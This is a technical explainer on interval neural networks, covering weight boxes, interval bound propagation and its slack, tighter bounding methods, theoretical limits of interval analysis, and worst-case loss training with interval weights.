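# Interval neural networks: training with bounded weights and a worst-case objective

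## What an interval neural network is

An interval neural network is a neural network whose weights are ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. It represents a family of functions, one for each way of picking a number from every range, so it produces a range of outputs for a given input. Researchers have built such networks since the early 1990s, at first to fit imprecise data. Later uses include putting error margins on predictions, proving properties of large networks, and training networks that still work after someone alters their weights.

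An ordinary feedforward network passes a list of numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each value it receives by a weight, adds the products and a number called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the right answer on one example. Standard training seeks a single value for each weight and bias so that the average loss over the training examples is as low as possible. It uses gradient descent, which adjusts these values in many small steps to lower the loss, based on gradients computed by an algorithm called backpropagation.

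### The weight box

Now replace each weight w by the interval [w − ε, w + ε], and do the same with the biases. (An interval [a, b] is the set of all real numbers from a to b, ends included.) The number w is the centre of the interval, and ε, half its width, is the radius. Radii can differ from weight to weight. If the network has D weights and biases in all, the intervals together mark out a region of D-dimensional space:

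B = [w₁ − ε₁, w₁ + ε₁] × … × [w_D − ε_D, w_D + ε_D]

The weight box is the set of all weight vectors in which each weight lies within its interval, which some papers call a hyperrectangle. With two weights it is a rectangle, and with three it is a rectangular box. The centre network is the ordinary network in which each weight is at the centre of its interval.

Storing a box takes two numbers per weight, where an ordinary network takes one. If any radius is above zero, the box contains infinitely many networks. Even listing its corners is impractical, because there are 2^D of them if no radius is zero, which is more than 10^300 for a toy network with a thousand weights. To learn something about all the networks in a box, one has to reason about the intervals directly, using interval arithmetic, the rules for adding and multiplying ranges.

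For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has inputs 1 and 2, centre weights 0.5 and −0.3, a radius of 0.1 on both weights, and no bias. With the centre weights, it computes 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which ReLU turns into 0. The largest weights in the intervals, 0.6 and −0.2, give 0.2. The smallest, 0.4 and −0.4, give −0.4, which ReLU also turns into 0. The possible outputs therefore fill the interval [0, 0.2], and the centre network's output is at the lower end of that interval rather than its midpoint.

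Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020) define interval neural networks formally in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*. Each weight and bias has a lower and an upper bound. Running the network means choosing a number from each interval and computing as usual. The network represents the set of all input–output pairs that some choice of numbers can produce. An ordinary network is the special case in which every interval is a single point.

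Standard training finds a single point in weight space. Training an interval network must choose both the position of the box and its width along each weight. Suppose the training procedure scores a box by the loss of its worst member. Shrinking the box removes members and adds none, so the worst loss can only fall or stay the same. The procedure may well shrink the box to a point unless the designer fixes the radii in advance, requires a minimum size or rewards width in some way.

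In *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, Wołczyk and colleagues (2022) give a computational reason for using a box instead of a ball or a shape that fits the good weight vectors more closely. The region of weight vectors that do well on a task is highly irregular, and finding the overlap of two such regions is NP-hard, which in practice means intractable for large networks. Finding the overlap of two boxes is easy because the intervals can be intersected one weight at a time. In exchange, they accept that the box leaves out good weight vectors.

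A box of weight intervals leaves out more when the weights depend more strongly on each other. Suppose a network with two weights and no activation function computes w₂·w₁·x, and its task is to return x. Every pair with w₁·w₂ = 1 solves the task perfectly, including (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1). But a box around (1, 1) with radius 0.1 also contains (1.1, 1.1), which multiplies the input by 1.21, and (0.9, 0.9), which multiplies it by 0.81. The good solutions lie along a curve, but a box lets each weight vary independently, so it cannot allow one weight to rise only if the other falls.

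### What the ranges are for

A computer stores a rounded copy of each weight. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 moves a weight by at most 0.005, so a box of radius 0.005 around the original weights contains the rounded network. If every network in the box performs acceptably, so does the rounded one. The problem is worse in analogue hardware, where components differ from their specification and drift with age and temperature. Garczarczyk (2000) gave a reason of this kind for interval weights in *Interval neural networks*, writing that they allow for "inaccuracies in technical realisation" of a neuron's input–output behaviour. The guarantee no longer holds if a weight drifts further than its radius.

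Weights also change when a network is trained further. Training on a new task adjusts them with no constraint to preserve performance on the old one, so the network can lose its earlier skill almost entirely, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. Wołczyk and colleagues give the example of a car that learns online during winter and must not forget how to drive in snow after learning new skills in summer. They find a box of weights in which every network handles the old task acceptably, then keep the weights inside that box during all later training.

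The remaining motive is doubt about the model itself. Wang, Shariatmadar and colleagues (2024), in *CreINNs*, point out that using a single number for each weight implies full certainty about which model is the true one, which limited data rarely justifies. Bayesian neural networks represent this uncertainty with a probability distribution over each weight. An interval gives only a lower and an upper bound, so it needs no assumption about the shape of a distribution, but it also doesn't show which weight settings in the box are more likely. Oala, Heiss and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Neural Networks*, put intervals around the weights of an already trained image-reconstruction network and use the width of the output range at each pixel to score how far to trust that pixel.

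Whether a wider box is better depends on which of these purposes it serves. For protection against rounding, drift and later training, the ideal is a wide box whose members all give nearly the same, correct answer. Such a box would be useless for an uncertainty score, because the output range has to widen exactly where the prediction is likely to be wrong.

### Other things with the same name

The name "interval neural network" leaves open which part of the network is an interval. Polozova and Saraev (2017), in *Interval-valued Data Forecasting Using Dual-parametric Neural Networks*, apply it very broadly, to any network with at least one interval among its inputs, outputs or weights. *Fuzzy Neural Networks Techniques*, a book chapter from the late 1990s by Ishibuchi and Nii, is more useful here because it presents the main constructions together.

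One kind of interval neural network has ordinary weights but takes intervals as inputs. In the chapter's example, a neuron has inputs [1, 2] and [2, 3], weights −2 and 1, and bias 1. Its weighted sum is [−1, 2], and applying a sigmoid (an S-shaped activation function with values between 0 and 1) gives [0.269, 0.881]. Interval inputs are useful for missing data, because an unmeasured attribute that must lie between 0 and 1 can be entered as [0, 1]. Ishibuchi and Nii gave a trained three-class network the pattern (0.8, unknown), and the three outputs were [0.00, 0.99], [0.00, 0.02] and [0.00, 0.99]. These outputs nearly rule out class 2 but leave the other two classes possible, so under their rule the pattern was not classified.

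Research on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that fool a classifier, also uses interval inputs, but Wołczyk and colleagues distinguish their work from it. A proof that a classifier withstands every small change to its input holds for one fixed set of weights and does not cover changes to those weights.

Another construction uses a pair of ordinary networks with no intervals inside them, one for a lower bound and one for an upper bound, which together enclose the data or the output of a third network. Ishibuchi and Nii trained the lower network with a penalty that faded over time for outputs below a data point and stayed at full strength for outputs above it, and trained the upper network the other way round. Because the two networks learn independently, the lower curve can rise above the upper one, as it does around the middle of the input range in one of the chapter's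 examples. Interval weights prevent this because each weight's lower end stays below its upper end, and interval arithmetic preserves that order through to the output. More fundamentally, two separately trained networks do not describe a box of good weights, and a network whose weights lie halfway between theirs may compute something unrelated to either.

Recent papers often reserve the name for networks whose weights and biases are intervals. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), on models of physical systems, explicitly makes this distinction and calls it "naive" to pass intervals through a network with ordinary weights. From here on, "interval neural network" means a network with interval weights and biases.

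### The early work

Interval inputs came before interval weights, at least in the group around Hisao Ishibuchi and Hideo Tanaka in Osaka. In *Learning Algorithms of Neural Networks for Interval-Valued Data*, Omae, Fujioka and colleagues (1991) wanted to sort samples into two groups when each attribute was known only as a range, making each sample a rectangle rather than a point. Their cost function was the largest squared error anywhere in the network's output interval, an early worst-case objective.

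They compared it with the obvious shortcut of training an ordinary network on the corners of the rectangles. With six rectangles and five hidden neurons, the ordinary network classified every corner correctly, but its boundary still cut through some of the rectangles. Adding midpoints would require 3^n training points for a sample with n attributes. The interval method classified all six rectangles correctly, but did less well when the two groups overlapped. On a small set of that kind, they judged the boundary more sensible when training used half the largest error plus half the smallest instead of the largest error alone. These are toy problems, and the comparison relies on looking at plots. Still, the difficulty is natural for worst-case training, because the worst samples dominate when not all samples can be classified correctly.

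Ishibuchi, Okada and Tanaka (1992), in *A Neural Network with Interval Weights and Its Application to Fuzzy Regression*, moved the intervals to the weights and biases. Their training data gave a target interval for each input, and a variant of backpropagation adjusted the weight intervals until the output interval matched. Kwon, Ishibuchi and Tanaka (1994), in *Neural Networks with Interval Weights for Nonlinear Mappings of Interval Vectors*, also allowed intervals in the inputs and called the result an interval neural network. Patil (1995), in *Interval Neural Networks*, considered interval data that come from measurement. If an instrument with accuracy Δ reads y, the true value is known only to lie in [y − Δ, y + Δ], so the training data are intervals.

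In the work on interval weights, the weights were given ranges so that the network would output the right range. Two papers examined which ranges such a network can produce. Baker and Patil (1998), in *Universal Approximation Theorem for Interval Neural Networks*, proved an interval counterpart of the classical theorem that ordinary networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set as closely as one likes. According to Wang and colleagues, Garczarczyk (2000) introduced interval networks to approximate continuous functions whose values are intervals, and tested them by simulation on regression tasks. His networks had four layers and a learning rule modelled on backpropagation.

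*Constructive approximation of continuous interval-valued functions* (2024) showed that for functions of one variable, only the output weights need to be intervals. The hidden layer's weights and thresholds can be ordinary numbers, provided one can choose a suitable sigmoidal activation function. Such theorems establish that a good network exists, but not that training will find it, and for a long time the evidence on training came from very small networks. Wang and colleagues complained in 2024 that even work from 2022 and 2023 had tested interval networks only on plain networks of a few layers. They adapted the design to ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier.

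### Summaries of larger networks

Interval weights can also arise without training. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal start from a finished ordinary network and ask what range its outputs can take when the inputs vary over a given set. This range is needed to check that a controller is safe. Exact methods exist, but the problem is NP-hard and computation time grows with the number of neurons. So they merge neurons within a layer to get a smaller network, and use interval weights to account for the detail lost in merging.

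When neurons are merged, giving each new connection the smallest interval that contains all the weights it replaces can exclude the original network's output, even in a very simple network. Suppose one input feeds two hidden neurons that both feed one output, with every weight equal to 1 and no biases. Input 1 gives output 2. If we merge the two hidden neurons, the smallest interval on each connection is the single point 1, so the merged network returns 1 instead of 2.

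Multiplying the weight interval by the number of merged neurons on the sending side fixes this. Suppose n neurons with values v₁, …, v_n send their outputs through weights between a and b. ReLU makes the values non-negative, so their weighted sum lies between a·(v₁ + … + v_n) and b·(v₁ + … + v_n). The total of the values is n times their average, so if the merged neuron holds the average, some weight in [n·a, n·b] delivers exactly the original weighted sum. In one of the paper's examples, two pairs of neurons merge, the four connections between them have weights 7, 10, 8 and 11, and the merged connection gets the interval [14, 22]. Bias intervals don't need this factor, because each neuron adds its bias once.

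Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal prove that the merged network can reproduce every input–output pair of the original, as long as the input and output layers stay unmerged. The weights that do this may differ from one input to the next, so no single choice of weights within the intervals is guaranteed to match the original on every input. The result is still enough for a safety proof, because if no output of the merged network is unsafe, no output of the original is. But the merged network can also produce outputs that the original never would, so an unsafe output from it does not prove that the original is unsafe.

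Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tried the method on a network from ACAS, a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. As expected, keeping more neurons made the computation slower and the output range tighter. More surprisingly, different ways of grouping the original neurons into the same number of merged neurons gave noticeably different output ranges. They left the choice of a good grouping to future work.

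## How bounds on the weights become bounds on the output

Interval bound propagation uses interval arithmetic to compute a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. The final range contains the output of every network in the weight box, but it can also contain values that none of them produces. Its width can therefore come both from real differences between the networks' outputs and from slack that the calculation adds.

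### One layer

Two intervals add end by end, and subtraction pairs opposite ends:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

Multiplication is less direct because a negative factor reverses the order of numbers. The smallest and largest products still occur at the ends of the two intervals, so four products are enough:

[a, b] × [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]

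For [0.4, 0.6] × [−1, 2] the four products are −0.4, 0.8, −0.6 and 1.2, which gives [−0.6, 1.2].

Signs often show in advance which products matter. After a ReLU layer no value is negative, so the largest product always uses the upper end of the weight interval. If that end is positive, it goes with the upper end of the input, and if it is negative, with the lower end. Oala and colleagues write this for a whole layer at once. Let l and u be the lower and upper bounds of the layer's inputs, W⁻ and W⁺ the matrices of lower and upper ends of the weight intervals, and b⁻ and b⁺ those of the biases. Then

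upper bound = ReLU( max(W⁺, 0)·u + min(W⁺, 0)·l + b⁺ )

lower bound = ReLU( max(W⁻, 0)·l + min(W⁻, 0)·u + b⁻ )

where max and min act on each entry separately. Suppose a neuron has inputs in [0, 0.2] and [1, 2], weights in [0.9, 1.1] and [−0.5, 0.1], and no bias. Before ReLU, the upper bound is 1.1 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 2 = 0.42 and the lower bound is 0.9 · 0 − 0.5 · 2 = −1. The second weight can have either sign, so both bounds use the upper end of its input. ReLU then turns [−1, 0.42] into [0, 0.42].

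The network's input is usually a list of exact numbers, some of which may be negative. The first layer's upper bound uses W⁺ for positive inputs and W⁻ for negative ones, and its lower bound does the reverse.

Centres and radii give another way to compute a layer. Let x be the centres of the inputs and r their radii, W the centres of the weights and ε their radii. Any weights in the box have the form W + δ, with each entry of δ at most ε in size, and any inputs have the form x + ρ, with each entry of ρ at most r. Multiplying out gives

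(W + δ)(x + ρ) = Wx + Wρ + δx + δρ

The last three terms can move the result away from Wx by at most

|W|r + ε|x| + εr

where the bars make every entry positive. An interval bias adds its own radius.

If the layer's input is a point, r is zero and only ε|x| remains. The bound is then exact, because some choice of weights pushes every product in the same direction. If weights and inputs both vary, the centre-radius formula can give too wide a range. Multiplying [0, 2] by [0, 2] gives [0, 4], but the formula gives 1 ± 3, or [−2, 4]. For a single layer, the formula's range is at most 1.5 times as wide as the range from the four products, and this example reaches that limit.

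### Activations, pooling and normalisation

An activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, tanh or the sigmoid, preserves the order of its inputs, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the exact range of outputs. Some activation functions fall and then rise. SiLU, defined as x/(1 + e^(−x)), is about −0.24 at −2 and 0 at 0, but falls to about −0.28 in between. If an interval contains the lowest point, the calculation has to include the value there as well as the values at the two ends.

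Convolutional layers use the same small set of weights at many positions in an image, and the formulas above apply at each position. They also apply to average pooling, which is a weighted sum with fixed weights. Max pooling keeps the largest value in a group, so its lower bound is the largest of the group's lower bounds, and its upper bound is the largest of the group's upper bounds.

Batch normalisation is harder to bound. It shifts and rescales each neuron's values using their mean and variance, which come from the current batch during training and from running averages afterwards. Later training changes the running averages unpredictably, so a bound computed earlier cannot cover them. Wołczyk and colleagues therefore left batch normalisation out of the networks in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*. Most standard convolutional networks include it, so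 the experiments on colour images used AlexNet, an older and simpler design without it.

This objection applies only if training continues after the bounds are in place. With frozen averages, batch normalisation multiplies each value by one constant and adds another, so interval bounds are easy to compute. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest freezing the averages after the first task, or replacing batch normalisation with layer or group normalisation, which take the mean and variance from the current example. Guarantees are still possible with these, but the interval bounds become loose because each neuron's value appears in the formula several times (directly, through the mean and through the variance).

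### Computing cost

Oala and colleagues estimate that computing the output bounds takes twice as much computation as an ordinary forward pass, since each weight is used in one product for the lower bound and one for the upper. They compare this with Monte Carlo dropout, a common way to estimate uncertainty that typically runs ten forward passes, each with randomly chosen neurons switched off. Wołczyk and colleagues also compute the centre network's output, so they estimate about three times the arithmetic of an ordinary pass.

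The highest figure comes from Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024). In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, they allow both factors of a matrix product to be intervals of any sign, and they say that bounding this product takes at most four ordinary matrix products. The centre-radius formula needs three, one for Wx and two for the radius when it is regrouped as |W|r + ε(|x| + r).

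These figures are operation counts, not running times. A graphics processor can run the separate propagations in parallel, and Wołczyk and colleagues found that training time barely changed. Every version multiplies the number of operations by a small constant that doesn't depend on the network's depth or width. No tighter method in the literature on interval weights has this property.

Computers also round each result, so a computed upper bound can be slightly below the true one. For a strict proof, the program has to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) moved their calculations from Python to a C++ library that does this. They believed they were the first to control rounding errors in this setting, but Sosnin and colleagues cite work from 2019 on certification that stays sound under floating-point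 arithmetic.

### Real width and slack

In a chain of ten layers with one neuron each, no biases, and every weight in [0.9, 1.1], an input of 1 gives the output range [0.9¹⁰, 1.1¹⁰], or about [0.35, 2.59]. Better arithmetic could not narrow this range, because the network outputs 0.35 when every weight is 0.9 and 2.59 when every weight is 1.1. Reducing the radius of the weight intervals from 0.1 to 0.01 narrows the range to about [0.90, 1.10]. At that radius, it takes a hundred layers to reach [0.37, 2.70].

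Suppose a neuron multiplies the input 2 by a weight in [0.9, 1.1], so its value h lies in [1.8, 2.2]. The next layer copies h into two neurons, and the layer after that subtracts one copy from the other. The weights in these two layers are fixed at 1 or −1. The output is h − h = 0 for every weight in the interval, but interval arithmetic gives [1.8, 2.2] − [1.8, 2.2] = [−0.4, 0.4] because it treats the two copies as unrelated numbers. This is called the dependency problem, and here it accounts for the entire width of the output interval.

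Usually the two kinds of width are mixed. If the copying weights also range over [0.9, 1.1], the output is h·(w₁ − w₂), which can take any value in [−0.44, 0.44]. Interval bound propagation first finds that each copy lies in [1.62, 2.42] and then returns [−0.8, 0.8]. Nearly half of that width is slack, but the slack can't be identified from the result alone. Training that minimises a loss computed from such bounds will therefore shrink radii to remove width that no network in the box exhibits.

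### Why the bounds grow with depth and width

The radius after one layer is (|W| + ε)r + ε|x|. The layer multiplies the incoming radius r by |W| + ε, and its own weight intervals add ε|x|. Each layer repeats this multiplication, so the radius grows with depth.

The output radius grows with the width of a layer because each entry is a sum over all the neurons in the layer below. If a neuron has 400 inputs, all equal to 1, and each weight has a radius of only 0.001, weights within the bounds can shift its value by 0.4 in either direction. The centre value Wx is a sum over the same 400 inputs, but its positive and negative terms largely cancel. The terms of the radius are all positive, so they add up. In a wide layer, the radius can therefore exceed the centre value in magnitude.

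Slack grows for a related reason. Suppose the neurons of the first layer have radii r, and the layers above it have fixed weight matrices W₂, …, W_L and no activation functions. The true radius of the output is |W_L⋯W₂|r, while interval bound propagation gives |W_L|⋯|W₂|r. Effects along different paths can cancel when the matrices are multiplied before taking absolute values, but interval bound propagation prevents this by taking absolute values at every layer. For h − h, the product of the two matrices is 1 · 1 + (−1) · 1 = 0, so the true radius is 0. The product of their absolute values is 2, which multiplies the radius of 0.2 to give the 0.4 found above.

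This loss is called the wrapping effect. Rotating the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] by 45 degrees stands it on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is about 1.41 times as wide as the original square. Rotating that box by another 45 degrees and wrapping it again gives a box twice as wide as the original, even though two 45-degree rotations without wrapping would map the square onto itself. After eight such steps, which make a full turn, the box is 16 times as wide as the original.

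Krukowski and colleagues calculated how loose interval bound propagation becomes in networks without activation functions whose layers are random rotations or reflections, which preserve lengths. For an interval around the input and n neurons per layer, the true output box is wider than the input box by a factor of about √(2n/π), regardless of depth. Interval bound propagation multiplies the width by that factor at every layer. For n = 100 the factor is about 8, so after five layers the bound is roughly 4,000 times too wide. ReLU changes these numbers, because a neuron whose interval lies wholly below zero outputs exactly zero and passes on no width. But Sosnin and colleagues also observe that the bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth in networks with ReLU and interval weights.

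A radius of ε on a weight in the last layer adds ε|x| to the radius of the output. A radius in the first layer passes through every later matrix, and each one can loosen the bound further, so intervals in early layers widen the output bounds most. The ten-layer chain is an exception because its output is a product of the weights, so the position of an interval makes no difference. In a wide network, an early neuron feeds many others, and interval arithmetic treats these as independent. Oala and colleagues found that this made training unstable in very deep networks. They recommend using a small learning rate or training the intervals in only the last several layers.

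In the early layers of the network, intervals on weights cause less slack than intervals on inputs. Each neuron in a fully connected layer has its own weights, so if the input is a point, the first-layer neurons can vary independently and every point in the box around their values is attainable. With one hidden layer, the range computed for each output is therefore exact if it is computed with the four products or the sign-split formulas. An interval on the input moves all the first-layer neurons together, so slack can appear one layer earlier.

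### Tighter bounds and their price

Affine arithmetic addresses the dependency problem by tracking which quantities depend on the same variable. It writes each quantity as a number plus multiples of shared unknowns that range over [−1, 1]. The neuron in the subtraction example becomes h = 2 + 0.2t, so h − h is exactly 0. In a larger example from Krukowski and colleagues, x, y and z lie in [−1, 1], and interval arithmetic bounds the sum of 1 + x + 2y and 1 − x − 2y + z by [−5, 9]. Affine arithmetic cancels x and y first, leaving 2 + z, which lies in [1, 3]. The set of values that a whole layer can take in this notation is a zonotope, a box that a linear map has stretched, sheared or flattened.

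ReLU is the difficult step because its slope changes at zero. If a neuron's range includes zero, the method replaces ReLU with a straight line and adds a new unknown to cover the error. For a neuron ranging over [−1, 1], the paper's method gives an expression with range [−0.25, 1], whereas plain interval arithmetic gives exactly [0, 1]. Affine arithmetic therefore loses some precision at each activation but avoids losing much more at each layer of weights. Because each such neuron adds an unknown, the amount of computation is hard to predict.

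Doubleton arithmetic, a tool for solving differential equations rigorously, separates the linear part of a set from the accumulated errors and stores the errors in a coordinate system chosen to limit wrapping. In the experiments, its bounds were nearly identical to those of affine arithmetic, but its running time grows with the cube of the widest layer's width. It took unacceptably long even on a small convolutional network for 32 × 32 colour images.

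To test how tight the bounds were, Krukowski and colleagues placed small boxes around images near a decision boundary and ran 1,000 random points from each box through the network. The width of the true output range lies between the spread of these samples and the width of the affine bound, and on several networks those two widths were close. Plain interval bounds were looser, and often showed only that a class probability lay between 0 and 1. The difference shrank when the network had been trained with interval bounds, and shrank further when that training used larger boxes. Slack therefore depends partly on the weights, and training can reduce it, although larger boxes also made good accuracy harder to reach.

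The discussion so far assumes uncertain inputs and fixed weights. With interval weights, a layer multiplies unknown weights by unknown inputs, so it is no longer linear in the unknowns, and affine arithmetic is no longer exact even for this step. Each weight also adds an unknown, so a single layer from 400 neurons to 400 adds 160,000.

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (Meyer, 2023) extends a symbolic method called ESIP to networks with interval weights. ESIP describes each neuron by a formula in the inputs plus an error term. With fixed weights, the formula is linear and has one coefficient per input. With interval weights, it has a term for every product of weights along a path through the network, and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. For three layers of 20 neurons, the table of coefficients would require up to 215 gigabytes.

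Meyer's preferred method uses derivatives instead. If an output never falls as a weight rises, the output is highest at the upper end of that weight's interval. So the method bounds the derivative of each output with respect to every uncertain quantity, evaluates the network at two opposite corners of the box, and widens the result wherever the sign of a derivative is unclear. It does this for every stretch of consecutive layers that ends at the current layer, and keeps the overlap of the resulting ranges. It gives the right answer on h − h because the derivative it computes with respect to the uncertain weight is zero.

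He compared the two methods on randomly generated ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer. With one layer, both gave the same output width. With two, the derivative method gave an average width of 201 in a quarter of a second, and ESIP gave 263 in about six minutes. With three, ESIP ran out of memory. In the usual setting, where only the inputs are uncertain, ESIP is often the better method, so rankings from that setting do not carry over to interval weights.

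The tightest bounds were still very wide, at 2,144 for three layers, 284,625 for five and about 44 billion for ten. The test was extreme because the networks were untrained and their weight intervals were drawn at random from [−1, 1]. The figures also don't separate the real width of the output range from the slack added by the method, and the comparison leaves out plain interval bound propagation. For networks with ten layers of 100 neurons, the method took about 47 minutes, and its running time grew roughly with the cube of both depth and width. That may be acceptable for checking a finished network once, but training would need such a calculation at every step.

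Sosnin and colleagues take a third approach, to account for attackers who alter part of the training data. They enclose in a weight box every set of weights that training could reach under such an attack, and they bound the outputs and gradients of all those networks during training. They compute these bounds with an adapted version of CROWN, a 2018 method that works backwards from the last layer to bound a network's output by linear functions of its input. With interval weights, the coefficients of these functions become intervals too.

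This version is not always tighter than plain propagation, because the result of multiplying interval matrices depends on the order of multiplication. In the subtraction example with copying weights in [0.9, 1.1], working backwards combines the last two layers first, which gives w₁ − w₂ in [−0.2, 0.2]. Multiplying by h then gives the exact range, [−0.44, 0.44]. But if a network subtracts two inputs, both equal to 2, and multiplies the difference by a weight in [0.9, 1.1], working forwards gives a difference of 0 and so an output of 0. Working backwards multiplies each input by the uncertain weight separately and gives [−0.4, 0.4].

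In tests on household electricity data, the linear bounds were tighter for deeper networks, while plain propagation sometimes gave tighter bounds for shallow, wide ones. Sosnin and colleagues therefore compute both and keep the tighter bound for each entry. For gradients they use only plain propagation, because linear bounds on some loss functions are very loose. For m layers of n neurons, the computation grows with m²n³ for the linear bounds and with mn² for plain propagation. Ignoring constant factors, the linear bounds take mn times as much computation, which is 1,600 times as much for four layers of 400 neurons.

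### What interval analysis can prove

Loose bounds might occur only in particular networks, in which case one could look for others that perform the same task and have tight bounds. Several theorems address this possibility, but they concern intervals on the input of a network with fixed weights.

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved a limit on interval analysis using three points on a line, where −2 and 2 belong to one class and 0 to the other. A ReLU network with a single hidden layer can correctly classify every input less than 1 away from any of these points, giving a negative output for the outer class and a positive one for the middle class. But there is no ReLU network, of any size or shape, for which interval analysis can prove that all these inputs are classified correctly.

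The proof starts from the inputs −1 and 1, where the output changes sign and, because it is continuous, must be 0. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two inputs, the bounds computed for some interval strictly between them include that value. Some interval inside (−1, 1) therefore has bounds that include 0, so interval analysis cannot prove that the output is positive there, even though it is.

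The theorem requires proofs for regions that come arbitrarily close to the boundary between the classes. For networks with one hidden layer, a stricter limit holds even when the regions stay well away from the boundary. It applies to points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating classes, when proofs are required within a radius α of each. No such network can meet this requirement for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, where the brackets mean rounding up. For α = 0.5, that is nine or more points.

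Slightly earlier, in 2020, Baader, Mirman and Vechev had proved a positive result. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, there is a network whose interval bounds on every box come within that tolerance of the function's true minimum and maximum. Other researchers then showed that two hidden layers suffice. These results are compatible with the three-point theorem because each network has a fixed tolerance, which eventually becomes too coarse near the class boundary, where the true output approaches zero. Proving that these networks exist doesn't make them easy to find, and Mirman and colleagues cite a proof that converting an arbitrary network into one that interval analysis can handle is NP-hard.

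Real networks compute with floating-point numbers, of which there are finitely many. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that this removes the limit. Their result covers any function on [−1, 1]^d, continuous or not, once its values are rounded to floating-point numbers. For most activation functions in use, including ReLU and the sigmoid, there is a floating-point network whose interval bounds on every box equal the exact minimum and maximum of the rounded function. The result holds even without an activation function, because rounding itself makes the network nonlinear. So for any robust floating-point classifier, there is a network that makes the same predictions and that interval analysis can prove robust. The three-point argument doesn't apply, since a floating-point network can jump from a negative to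 a positive output between neighbouring inputs without passing through zero.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that limits on what networks can express cannot explain why provably robust image classifiers remain less accurate than ordinary ones. But training may not find a network that is both accurate and provably robust, just as it may not find the networks that the approximation theorems for interval weights show to exist. The earlier constructions over the real numbers also needed very large weights or intermediate values.

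Part of this carries over to weight intervals. If only the first layer has interval weights, it maps a given input to a box of values, and the remaining layers form an ordinary network with an interval input. The result on repeated values then applies directly to those layers. If they give the same output at two points, some box strictly inside the box spanned by those points has bounds that include that output. Intervals in the later layers can only widen the bounds, so weight boxes can also produce slack.

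The three-point theorem does not apply to training with interval weights, because it requires proofs up to the edge of regions that the data determine, while the designer or the training procedure chooses the size of the weight box. The positive theorems apply even less. A network with tight bounds for every input box may still have an output that changes greatly when its weights change slightly. Very large weights would make this more likely, because later layers multiply any disturbance from earlier ones.

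Interval bounds on the output vary continuously with the radii of the weight box and shrink to the centre network's output as the radii go to zero. So if the centre network scores the correct class strictly above the others on an example, interval bound propagation can prove that every network in some box of positive radius around it also classifies that example correctly. Slack and depth determine how small that radius has to be.

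## The worst-case loss and the worst-case accuracy

A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. For an example whose true class is y, the usual loss is cross-entropy:

ℓ(z, y) = ln( 1 + Σ exp(z_i − z_y) )

Here z_i is the logit of class i, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. The loss depends only on the differences between logits. It is close to 0 when the true class's logit is much larger than the others. With two classes, equal logits give a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693.

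Let L(w) be the average loss of the network with weights w over the training examples. Standard training minimises L(w). With interval weights, the problem has two levels:

choose a box B, of at least a given size, to minimise the maximum of L(w) over all w in B

The inner maximum is the true worst-case loss. Wołczyk and colleagues pose this min-max problem in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* and also require each new task's box to lie inside the previous task's box.

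### Estimating the inner maximum

Finding the worst network exactly is computationally intractable in general. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) builds on work by Katz and colleagues to show that finding the largest loss of a ReLU network over a box of inputs is NP-hard.

This result also applies to weight boxes. Suppose an extra layer in front of the network copies each input value and adds a bias to it. (A large constant in these biases keeps ReLU from changing the values, and the next layer subtracts it.) If only these biases have intervals, choosing their values shifts each input within a range. Finding the worst network in this weight box is then the same problem as finding the worst input.

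*Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that verifying a network's output range remains NP-hard for networks with one input and one output. By the same construction, a weight box can be hard to analyse even when only one bias in it varies.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) concludes that letting the weights range over an uncertainty set makes verification strictly harder than uncertain inputs do, and puts it outside the polynomial hierarchy, a family of complexity classes that includes NP.

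In practice, one has to estimate the maximum from below or from above. Gradient ascent estimates it from below. It starts from a network in the box, changes the weights in small steps that raise the loss, and moves any weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest endpoint. The final network is in the box, so its loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss, but the search may miss a worse network.

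Misses of this kind occur even in small networks. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) searched for small changes to an image of a handwritten eight that would make a network misclassify it. They ran 200 steps of gradient ascent from each of ten random starting points, and the network still classified the worst image they found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an allowed change that the network classified as a two.

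Interval bound propagation gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which is necessary for a guarantee. Computing a lower bound as well is useful because the true worst-case loss lies between the two.

### The interval loss bound

Suppose interval bound propagation has shown that, on a given example, the logit of class i lies in [l_i, u_i] for every network in the box. Take the lower bound for the true class and the upper bounds for all the others, and apply cross-entropy to these worst-case logits:

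worst-case cross-entropy = ln( 1 + Σ exp(u_i − l_y) )

The interval loss bound is the average of this quantity over all examples. Gowal and colleagues used this construction in 2018 for intervals on the input, and Wołczyk and colleagues applied it to weight boxes. *HINT* (2024) later used the same loss for continual learning, with a second network generating the weight boxes.

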